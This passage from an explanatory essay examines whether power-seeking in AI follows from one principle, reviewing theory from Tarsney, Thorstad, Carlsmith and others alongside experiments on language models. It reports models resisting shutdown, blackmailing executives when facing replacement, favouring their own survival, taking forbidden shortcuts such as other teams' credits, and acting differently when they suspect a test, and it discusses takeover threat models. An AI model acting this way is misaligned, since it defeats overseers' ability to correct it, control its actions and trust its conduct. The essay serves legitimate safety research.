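Numerical measures of power can't avoid this problem. One that Tarsney considered is the highest probability the agent could give a set of outcomes, such as "first or second place", averaged over every possible set. The veto and the boost both score 31/48. Turner and colleagues averaged what agents could achieve over randomly drawn goals, which also produces a tie if the values of the four places are independent and uniformly distributed. Empowerment is about 0.42 bits for the veto and half that for the boost, but a robot that wants only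 first place will still choose the boost.

The robot's choice depends on a feature of its goal that none of these measures includes. It prefers the veto when the middle two of the values it gives the four places add up to more than the highest and lowest. Tarsney concluded that if a notion of power ignores how agents get their goals, it will either leave some positions unranked or fail to predict what agents choose.

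The items on these lists compete with each other. A robot with a limited budget might have to choose between a backup battery, which protects it from one kind of disaster, and a faster processor, which makes its preferred outcome more likely. Both purchases could count as gaining power, but we can't predict from that which one the robot will make.

### Why near-absolute power is an exception

The conflict between the two kinds of agent disappears if the robot can choose its place. Tarsney called this absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better for any expected utility maximiser, and many will take large risks to reach it. If the alternative is the boost, the robot that wants only first place will accept up to a 1/2 chance of failure to gain absolute power, while the robot that wants only to avoid last place will accept up to a 1/6 chance.

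Real agents can't be certain of anything this complicated, but Tarsney showed that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Suppose the robot can make any one place 97% likely, leaving 1% for each of the others. The hard-to-please robot then has an expected utility of 0.97, and the easy-to-please one has 0.99. Both would choose this power over the boost.

One exception is a robot that wants only to avoid last place and already has the veto. It would turn down the 97% offer because it is already certain to get what it wants. Tarsney similarly expected near-absolute power to tempt most expected utility maximisers unless they already had very good prospects or seeking it had very serious downsides.

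The theory is therefore most useful for predicting the behaviour of an AI system with a good chance of dominating everyone else. In a world with many powerful agents, as Tarsney noted, nobody can get close to absolute power. Seeking more power is risky and may mean giving up other things, such as a quiet private life.

### From useful to pursued to catastrophic

Even if most agents would benefit from power, it doesn't follow that they will try to get it, or that they will go to extremes. Thorstad separated three claims that arguments about AI risk often run together:

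- **Goal Realization:** Some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** They would be likely to pursue them to such a degree that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

Money illustrates the gaps between these claims. It would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people pursue some money, far fewer would rob a bank for it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

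The first two claims differ in the same way as Gallow's distinction between having something and pursuing it. He warned that the phrase "will be incentivised" can hide this distinction. Saying that an AI system will be incentivised to get resources might mean that resources would help it if it had them, or that trying to get them is its best option. The first meaning is easier to defend, but only the second helps us predict what the system will do.

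To explain the list, a principle needs to support only Goal Pursuit, not Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Power could explain why AI systems seek computers even if they never seek enough of them to harm anyone. Some of Thorstad's objections to the theorems therefore concern the danger of AI, not whether the list has a single source.

Thorstad (2024) reviews the main results in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*. Those of Turner and Tadepalli and of Krakovna and Kramar support Goal Pursuit for keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but not for power more generally. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved a result about trade-offs between regions. It could mean disaster for the people in a region, but only if the agent cares less about those people than about what it could do with their resources. The theorem takes the agent's values as given, so it does not show whether this condition holds.

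Turner and colleagues came closest to a general claim about power. But Thorstad thinks their result about shutdown would only explain why we might not be able to switch off an AI system that was already trying to disempower humanity, not why it was trying to do so. Power in their theorem means being in a good position to achieve one's own goals, and an agent could want that in order to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea.

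Thorstad also objected to counting rearranged reward functions. Suppose a person can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of someone eager to rob her. If blackmail and murder are also options, most rearrangements favour a crime, but this person is no more likely to commit one. The rearrangements describe agents with other values, and we need a reason to think this person could easily have been one of them.

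Krakovna and Kramar's result for trained agents partly answers this objection, but only if the goals that training leaves open really are equally likely.

Tarsney's results support Goal Pursuit for pairs of positions that his relations can rank. He acknowledged that real AI systems might predictably have values that make them uninterested in power. But he thought that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be "more than enough to worry about".

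### More resources than what?

Sharadin argued that the convergence thesis is incomplete until we specify the baseline that resources are compared with. Bostrom's thesis is about things that raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal, and chances can only be raised relative to a baseline.

It is hard to find the right baseline for judging whether an action promotes a goal. Comparing the action with doing nothing doesn't always work. Suppose a job applicant named Artie will get the job if he does nothing and lose it if he does anything at all. Doing nothing is the best way to promote his goal, but it can't raise his chances above what they would be if he did nothing. Sharadin's solution is to compare actions with each other, so that Artie promotes his goal by doing nothing *rather than* writing to the department.

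This makes some alarming statements less alarming. For example, a man with almost any goal has a reason to eat people rather than eat poison, but this should worry his neighbours only if those are likely to be his only choices.

Sharadin applied the same test to resources. Acquiring extreme amounts of resources rather than none would promote almost any goal, but this is dangerous only if an agent has to choose between those extremes, which we could prevent by giving every agent a basic income. Acquiring extreme amounts *rather than moderate ones* would be dangerous in many more situations, but it doesn't promote every goal. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to get it with $1 as with $1 million.

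Some philosophers think that an action promotes a goal if it makes the world fit the goal better, whether or not it changes the probability of complete success. Sharadin argued that this view doesn't help Bostrom either. If an agent wants to count every grain of sand on a beach, a world in which it has counted 99% of them fits its goal better than one in which it has counted half. But giving the agent a fortune doesn't by itself increase the count.

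The obvious reply is that some goals are open-ended. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi could always use another computer. Sharadin answered that nobody has shown most goals are like this. Even for an agent with an open-ended goal, acquiring extreme amounts of resources is harder than acquiring moderate amounts, and the attempt can fail in worse ways.

Tarsney's definitions have the form that Sharadin wants, because they always compare one position with another. Their main disagreement is therefore about how much the extra resources are worth. An expected utility maximiser that wants to buy gum might prefer $1 million to $1 if it could use the money to make the purchase slightly more certain, for example by sending a second person to the shop. If this raised its chance of getting the gum from 99.9% to 99.99%, it would accept at most about a 0.09% risk of failure to get the money.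 For goals like this, resources may be convergent in Tarsney's sense, but almost any drawback to acquiring them would outweigh their benefit.

### Adding the agent's circumstances

In a later essay that considers the downsides of seeking power, Carlsmith admitted having previously left the idea of instrumental convergence "too amorphous". An AI system with *some* incentive to seek power won't necessarily do so, because its other motives and its alternatives also matter. The system must be able to make and carry out plans, and it must care about consequences far enough ahead for the power to be useful. Seeking power must also be better, by the system's own standards, than its best alternative.

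Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack into her company's payment system and steal about $10 million. She thinks she has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but even if she succeeds, she will have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on four things besides her chance of success:

- how satisfied she is with her present life
- how much she wants the money
- how much she dislikes lying and stealing
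- how much she fears getting caught

Suppose she values her present life at 60, life on the run with the money at 90 and getting caught at 0, and that the lying and stealing would take 20 off the value of success. With an even chance of success, the theft is worth 1/2 × (90 − 20) + 1/2 × 0 = 35, which is less than 60, so she stays honest. She would steal only if her chance of success were above 6/7.

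If success were certain, the theft would be worth 70, and she would steal the money. If she could also find a method that involved less lying, her scruples might subtract only 5, and the theft would be worth 85. She would then steal even if she valued her present life at 80.

Carlsmith thought the classic arguments about AI takeover are usually about a system in this last position. Such a system can take over the world very easily and in many ways, so it has little reason to fear failure and can probably find a method that doesn't conflict with its scruples. Only a weak form of instrumental convergence is then necessary, since the system only has to prefer the results of a takeover to its best alternative. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier version of this analysis, adds that the trade-offs become much more complex without assuming that takeover is easy. This is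 close to what Tarsney found about near-absolute power, though Carlsmith reached it without Tarsney's theorems.

A critic pointed out that countries seek power without usually trying to destroy all their rivals. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agreed that the force of convergence arguments is still under investigation, but suggested strengthening them by assuming more about the environment. AI systems might face hostile conditions, in which people constantly replace them with better models, take the products of their work and frustrate most of their goals. In Carlsmith's terms, such systems would have little satisfaction to lose.

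Cappelen and colleagues would estimate the danger from three probabilities: that an AI system seeks power and self-preservation, that people treat it very badly, and that catastrophe follows if both happen. They also noted that countries deter each other partly because they are similarly strong, and that people and a superintelligent system might not be.

These replies make convergence more useful for prediction by adding information about the agent and its situation. This weakens the one-principle view, which was meant to predict the behavior of agents whose goals we don't know.

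### What would make power more than a label

A single principle that explains the list should exclude some candidates, rank the options an agent is likely to face, and predict what the agent will give up to get them.

Power is weakest as a principle for excluding candidates. In the sense of inclusion, it covers anything that adds an option without removing one. Timekeeping qualifies because an agent can ignore a free clock, but the birthday candles qualify for the same reason. Interiority excludes the candles, but few real resources satisfy it. The version of the principle that covers most of the list therefore also covers many things that nobody would put on it. To exclude them, we have to consider what the agent would give up to have them, as Yudkowsky did when he rejected keeping humans around for their possible contributions to paperclip science.

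Power ranks some options, but Proposition 5 shows that it can't rank them all unless we know more about the agent's goals. It is most useful for forecasting trade-offs, where it can give figures that the phrase "useful for a wide range of final goals" can't. In the team match, it gives a minimum risk that every robot with a goal would accept, and an observer could check this figure without first seeing the robot resist.

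The forecasts are more precise when we know whether an agent is easy or hard to please and how good its prospects already are. For a trained system, we would have to learn this by studying the system itself, because it can't be derived from a theorem about random agents.

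## Whether trained models show one tendency or many separate ones

Finding out whether one mechanism causes the listed behaviours in a trained system takes experiments, because a proof about ideal agents can't settle it. Since 2025, researchers have run many such experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) notes that Perez and colleagues had already reported power-seeking tendencies in such models in 2022. Most of the newer experiments measure only one behaviour, such as resistance to shutdown, but a few compare several.

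### What each view predicts

If one mechanism produces all the behaviours, they should vary together. A model that resists shutdown more than other models do should also take more resources. An instruction or a round of training that weakens one behaviour should weaken the rest. If each behaviour has its own mechanism, each should depend on its own triggers.

These patterns can mislead, though. Pupils at a strict school may run, cheat and litter less than pupils at a lax one, even if the three offences have different motives, because the school's discipline reduces all of them. Safety training could likewise reduce several behaviours in a model even if they have separate causes. Conversely, behaviours that come from a single planner may look unrelated, because the planner won't show all of them in every situation. For example, a chess robot that has plenty of money and a technician standing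 by its plug will guard the plug without trying to get more money.

A better test, drawn from the example of the robot guarding its plug, is to make the behaviour useless and see whether it stops, as it would in a planner.

Experimenters also have to rule out two other explanations. A model may be following instructions, including confusing ones, or it may be imitating text. People have written many stories about computers that resist being shut down, and a model may continue a prompt that resembles the start of one.

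### Benchmarks that pool several behaviours

InstrumentalEval, a 2025 benchmark, uses 76 written scenarios to test for six kinds of behaviour: evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deception. A second model judges whether each response shows the behaviour being tested.

In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) tested how far one added instruction could shift the share of Qwen3 models' responses that counted as instrumental. One instruction told the model to put finishing its objective first and preserve its ability to act. The other required transparency and forbade deception, resistance to shutdown, self-copying and similar behaviour. In the larger of two instruction-trained models, 81.69% of responses counted as instrumental with the first instruction and 2.82% with the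 second.

Hoscilowicz reported only the pooled rates. If the six categories are about the same size, at least five of them must have changed to produce a gap this large. A single tendency could explain this, but the second instruction named most of the behaviours that it suppressed, so it may have reduced them together even if they had no common cause.

The first instruction states a general aim, so it comes closer to testing one principle. But it also tells the model to keep control of the resources it needs, so a model that does this is following the instruction. Imitation could also explain much of the score. Hoscilowicz included base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions, and they still scored 60% and 66% with the first instruction.

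Alparslan and colleagues used the same benchmark to follow one model, OLMo-3, through its later training. The model learned first from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers. Finally, it was rewarded for correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics and coding. The table shows how its score changed and how many scenarios switched between showing instrumental behaviour and not.

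| Stage of training | Scenarios with instrumental behaviour | Stopped since the first stage | Started since the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 19 (25.0%) | – | – |
| After comparisons | 29 (38.2%) | 8 | 18 |
| Step 200 of reward training | 35 (46.1%) | 6 | 22 |
| End of reward training | 9 (11.8%) | 13 | 3 |

The final fall followed training on mathematics problems, which don't teach a model to accept shutdown or to be honest with its boss. Alparslan and colleagues suggested that this kind of training narrows a model's responses to the patterns that earn rewards. They also found a fall in a larger version of OLMo-3, from 35.5% to 22.4%.

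A single tendency explains less well which scenarios produce instrumental behavior. If the model behaved instrumentally whenever its overall tendency exceeded a scenario's threshold, then as the tendency grew, the behavior should appear in new scenarios and persist in the old ones. But by the time the number of scenarios with the behavior had risen from 19 to 29, 8 of the original 19 had dropped out.

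Some of these switches may be errors by the judge. When a second judge model scored the same responses, the two judges agreed on 69% on average, and on only 55% at the peak. Alparslan and colleagues also gave no separate scores for the six categories, so we can't tell whether shutdown evasion and deception rose and fell at the same time.

The benchmark's wording also makes it hard to tell instrumental reasoning from obedience. In one scenario, the model is organising a climate conference that some influential sceptics plan to attend. The prompt asks how it would handle them, including any steps that people "may not immediately notice", so a model that lists covert steps may only be doing what it was asked.

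Another study shows that training on one subject can change behaviour much more widely. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) compared 15 models, including some that researchers had made harmful by training them on trivia or code, and some that they had then repaired. Models that behaved more harmfully also stated more harmful intentions, with a correlation of 0.90. A high correlation is unsurprising, since the researchers had deliberately made some models bad and others good. The correlation also concerns harmfulness in general, which a model can show without seeking resources or resisting shutdown.

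### Whether a model that does one thing does the others

People who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a general factor called *g*, which they find by factor analysis, a method for explaining many scores with a few hidden quantities.

*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) applied the method to AI behaviour, testing 24 models on 904 scenarios. These covered 37 behaviours, including honesty, manipulation, accepting human correction, and deferring to authority instead of seeking power. Models that scored well on one behaviour tended to score well on the others, and Petrova and Burden concluded that there is a general alignment factor like *g*.

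This is the most direct evidence of behaviours varying together, but it is weak evidence for a common instrumental drive. Most of the 37 behaviours, such as flattering users or giving in to adversarial prompts, are not on any of the lists. A factor that covers both flattery and power-seeking may measure how thoroughly a company has trained its model to behave well. There were also fewer models than behaviours, and several models came from the same company.

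A single judge model scored everything, which could make the scores look more alike than they are. Its scores correlated well with those of human raters (0.84), but the judge and the raters agreed much less about which failures had occurred.

In the one exception Petrova and Burden reported, models with higher self-preservation scores tended to score lower on general alignment. If a high score means good behaviour, as it does for the other behaviours, then models that handled threats to their existence better tended to be less aligned in general, which a single factor would not predict. If a high score instead means more self-preservation, the result is what a single factor would predict.

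Studies that combined different benchmarks have found less evidence of a single tendency. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models. One factor explained 47% of the variation and three explained 77%, and the three-factor model fitted much better. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a median correlation of only 0.22 between benchmarks for AI agents and concluded that this was too low to infer a shared safety factor.

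By contrast, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found strong evidence of a single factor, but it tested only whether models refuse harmful requests, across many topics. A broad set of tests therefore tends to give more factors than a narrow one, so it is hard to say how many tendencies a model has without first deciding which behaviours to include.

If skill at planning were the common cause, more capable models should behave worse. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tested how often models under pressure chose dangerous tools, found almost no correlation (about 0.10) between general capability and safety. The rate of dangerous choices depended heavily on the subject, and was higher for cybersecurity and self-proliferation (spreading copies of oneself) than elsewhere.

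### What makes models resist shutdown

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research measured only resistance to shutdown. They gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Some models interfered with the shutdown and kept working.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the prompt also told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the prompt told it to comply even if this interfered with its task, and 2% when the prompt put shutdown ahead of "literally any other instruction".

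In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued that the instructions were to blame. The user had asked the model to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it could not do both. The team built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times. Their measure was stricter than Palisade's, counting a model as compliant only if it went straight to the step that would shut it down.

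| What Gemini 2.5 Pro learned | Compliance |
|---|---|
| The next request will cause a shutdown | 7% |
| The same, with advance notice that it must allow a shutdown | 84% |
| The same, with a clear statement that shutdown comes before every other instruction | 100% |
| The same, with news that a newer model will replace it after its machine is wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after it has submitted its answers | 100% |

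With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time. The team didn't claim its wording would always work. Palisade's own clarified prompts had worked less well, including when the team tried them in its version of the test.

The last row of the table matters most for whether the drives have a common cause. All three models accepted shutdown once they had finished their work, as planners would if they resisted shutdown only to complete a task. A separate drive to stay on should have made them resist even then.

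One commenter on the post argued that this was still instrumental convergence, because the models had inferred that a shutdown would prevent them from doing something, even if they gave higher priority to following explicit instructions. The commenter doubted that anybody could write a prompt forbidding every harmful action that might be useful.

Another participant distinguished narrow from general convergence. Narrow convergence means that a model resists shutdown because it would interrupt the current task. In general convergence, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. This participant thought the results fitted the narrow kind so well that they were no longer evidence for the general one. The first commenter replied that general convergence was only narrow reasoning applied to more and more tasks.

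On the common-cause view, the first commenter is right about what to look for. A single planner doesn't need a general tendency to survive if it can notice when survival helps. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) similarly attributes such behaviour to systems pursuing goals with tools and an awareness of their situation, not to a survival instinct. But the shutdown test can't show that the same reasoning leads a model to acquire resources or protect its goals. It also can't distinguish planning from obedience, because the goal the models were protecting was itself an instruction.

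### Replacement without a reason to resist

In *Agentic misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers tried to separate two possible triggers for harmful behavior. They put 16 models in charge of email at fictional companies. Sometimes the emails revealed that another model would soon replace the one reading them, and sometimes that the company's plans conflicted with the model's assigned goal. The emails also gave the model a chance to blackmail an executive or, in another scenario, to leak secrets to a competitor.

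When both triggers were present, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 80%, GPT-4o 15% and Qwen3-235B 9%. Llama 4 Maverick never did so with the original prompt, but a small addition to it raised the rate to 12%. Either trigger alone was also enough to produce harmful behaviour, and the researchers saw none when both were absent.

The model's behavior under a goal conflict without a threat of replacement fits a planner, since the model is serving the goal it was given. Its behavior under a threat without a goal conflict is harder to explain this way, because the model had no assigned goal of its own and its replacement would do the same job better. An agent that cared only about the company's work should have welcomed the replacement. The result therefore suggests either a separate tendency towards self-preservation or the imitation of stories.

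Imitation is a serious possibility here. The researchers arranged the plot so that blackmail looked like the only way to prevent the shutdown, which was minutes away, with colleagues out of reach. A person asked to finish the story would probably choose blackmail too. But Anthropic took the models' reasoning as evidence of strategy, because the models often wrote that blackmail was wrong and then chose it on the grounds that it would work.

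In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) showed 23 models the performance figures of an old system and a slightly better new one, and asked whether to replace the old one. Each model answered twice using the same figures, once in the role of the old system and once in the role of the new one. The self-preservation rate is how often a model recommended keeping the old system when in the old system's role but recommended replacing it when in the new system's role.

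Most of the models had rates above 40%. When playing the old system, they cited switching costs that the scenario didn't include, and when playing the new one, they dismissed those costs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 3.5%, and a fast version of Grok 4 had the highest, 77.7%. But a low rate isn't always a sign of good judgement, because when the researchers used real names and real benchmark results, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced even by some weaker models.

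The models reversed themselves less often when they reasoned more. Qwen3-8B reversed itself 85.6% of the time without a reasoning step and 41.6% with one. The rate for gpt-oss-20b fell from 69.8% to 37.9% as the researchers increased its reasoning effort. If the models had reached these answers by working out that survival is useful, more reasoning should have produced more reversals. The pattern looks more like quick identification with an assigned role than like planning.

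The reversals also had their own triggers. Calling the new system a fine-tuned version of the old one reduced their rate, and calling it a competitor raised it slightly. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted its own successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials but Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although Claude had the stronger results.

Migliarini and colleagues measured only self-preservation, but we can compare their results with Petrova and Burden's ranking of 24 models by general alignment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best in both studies, as we would expect if a single factor explained both results. GPT-5.2 ranked third for general alignment, but its chat version had a self-preservation rate of 61.3%. So a model can behave well in most respects and still favour its own survival in this test.

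### When a shortcut is no longer useful

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) is the closest thing to a direct test of instrumental reasoning. It uses seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The official procedure is to scale down services and ask for an extension, and the shortcut is to take credits from another team. Other tasks let models borrow a more privileged account or override controls that would shut something down. Some shortcuts match items on the lists, such as acquiring resources, while others are just ways of getting a job done.

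Ten models did each task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). The table gives the rate for each condition, out of 210 runs.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 (1.9%) |
| Monitoring | 6 (2.9%) |
| Vague rules | 14 (6.7%) |
| Critical stakes | 4 (1.9%) |
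| Critical stakes and a threat to existence | 3 (1.4%) |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 (8.1%) |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 (0.5%) |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 (17.6%) |

The two conditions in which the rules allowed the shortcut are the most informative, because obedience can't explain the difference between them. The models almost never took the shortcut when it was useless, and they took it most when it was the only way to finish the task. Both results fit means-end reasoning, and the first counts against a separate drive to acquire resources.

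The models' messages support the same conclusion. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 positive cases with help from other models and found that 83 were genuine shortcuts taken to complete the task. In 78 of these, the model itself connected the shortcut to its task, and in 74 it had tried the official procedure first.

The lack of any effect from higher stakes seems to be only weak evidence against planning. A planner should take more risks when more depends on success, but the researchers raised the stakes only in runs where the official procedure worked. Models almost always finished the task in those runs, so they had little to gain from a shortcut.

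Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. The Gemini models took shortcuts at a higher rate than the other models on every task, which is what we would expect if one tendency differed in strength between models. But three of the seven tasks produced 73 of the cases, so the opportunities a task offered also affected how often models took shortcuts.

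The models may have differed in their willingness to break a rule to finish a task, rather than in their ability to plan. In one run with a blocked procedure, both GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 scaled down services, asked for an extension and ended up 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and explained that the finance department could sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

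A follow-up with the two Gemini models supports this reading. When the researchers repeated the blocked condition on the three tasks with the most cases, the models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding the models to report problems instead of breaking the rules reduced this to 4 of 18. Giving them an approved way to record that the task was stuck, so that honesty counted as success, also reduced it to 4 of 18.

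The same planning may therefore underlie several kinds of shortcut, while the differences between models come mostly from how firmly each one sticks to rules. That would be a common cause relevant to the lists, but a limited one. The models were planning over short periods to complete tasks they had just been given, and Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests. Their tasks also did not test whether models with different final goals would converge on the same behaviour.

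Their review of earlier work describes a similar study by Hopman and colleagues from March 2026, which covered self-preservation, resource acquisition and goal-guarding in realistic settings. The study found that models rarely showed these behaviors under ordinary prompts but responded strongly to added phrases that encouraged them to act on their own initiative.

### Looking for a shared representation

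Researchers can't tell from a model's behaviour alone whether two actions have the same cause inside the model, so some look at its internal activity. A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A concept such as politeness may correspond to a direction in that space. Researchers can shift the model's activity in that direction, a technique called steering, and see whether its behaviour changes.

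According to *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026), a direction that controls a behaviour should produce or strengthen it when added and suppress it when removed. Earlier work found a direction like this for refusing harmful requests. That direction seems to cover many topics, which fits the single factor that *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* found in refusals.

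Researchers could test instrumental goals in the same way. They would find a direction by comparing how a model processes questions about being shut down and other questions. They would then add or remove that direction while the model worked on a different task, such as managing a budget or responding to a proposed change to its goals. If removing it made the model less likely to take another team's credits, that behaviour and the model's responses to shutdown would probably share a mechanism, whereas if only the responses to shutdown changed, the two would probably be separate.

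Steering research has so far tended to study behaviours one at a time. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) includes "survival-instinct" among several traits, such as conscientiousness, each with its own prompts. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, studied only shutdown, in a very small model, and pointed out the difference between self-preservation and self-reference. That difference would matter for the test because questions about shutdown are also questions about the model itself, so a direction found from them might control only whether the model talks about itself.

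A direction that controlled both shutdown resistance and resource-taking might represent planning towards a goal, but it might equally represent willingness to break rules or the character of a villainous computer. To tell these apart, researchers would have to check whether the direction also affected rule-breaking that served no goal, or stories unrelated to the model's own task.

### Models that suspect a test

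Many models recognise that they may be in an experiment. In Google DeepMind's original test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle in 33% of the cases where it failed to comply. After advance notice of a shutdown, it failed less often, but its reasoning raised this possibility in 89% of those failures. A model that takes the shutdown for a puzzle may resist because it thinks the user wants it to solve the puzzle.

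Suspecting a test can also make models behave better. Anthropic asked Claude to decide, before acting, whether it was being tested, and Claude misbehaved less when it concluded that it was. Migliarini and colleagues told two versions of Qwen3-30B, "This is an evaluation". The self-preservation rate fell from 33.2% to 19.7% in the version that reasons before answering and hardly changed in the other. But the reasoning version's results varied so much between runs that the fall could be due to chance.

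The opposite effect is possible too. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that models may misbehave because they detect that researchers are looking for misbehavior.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues designed their tasks to look like ordinary work, and only 11 of the 1,680 runs showed clear signs that the model suspected a test. Ten of those 11 involved no shortcut. Models may have suspected a test in more runs, because they can do so without writing it down and some companies hide their models' full reasoning.

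This problem affects comparisons between behaviours as well as the measured rates. If models behave well whenever they detect a test, those that detect tests more often will score better on shutdown, resources and deception alike. The three scores would then vary together across models even if nothing else linked them. And if the shutdown scenario looks like a test while the budget scenario looks like ordinary work, the same model may behave well in the first and badly in the second, making one tendency look like two. Researchers would need equally believable scenarios to compare the behaviours fairly.
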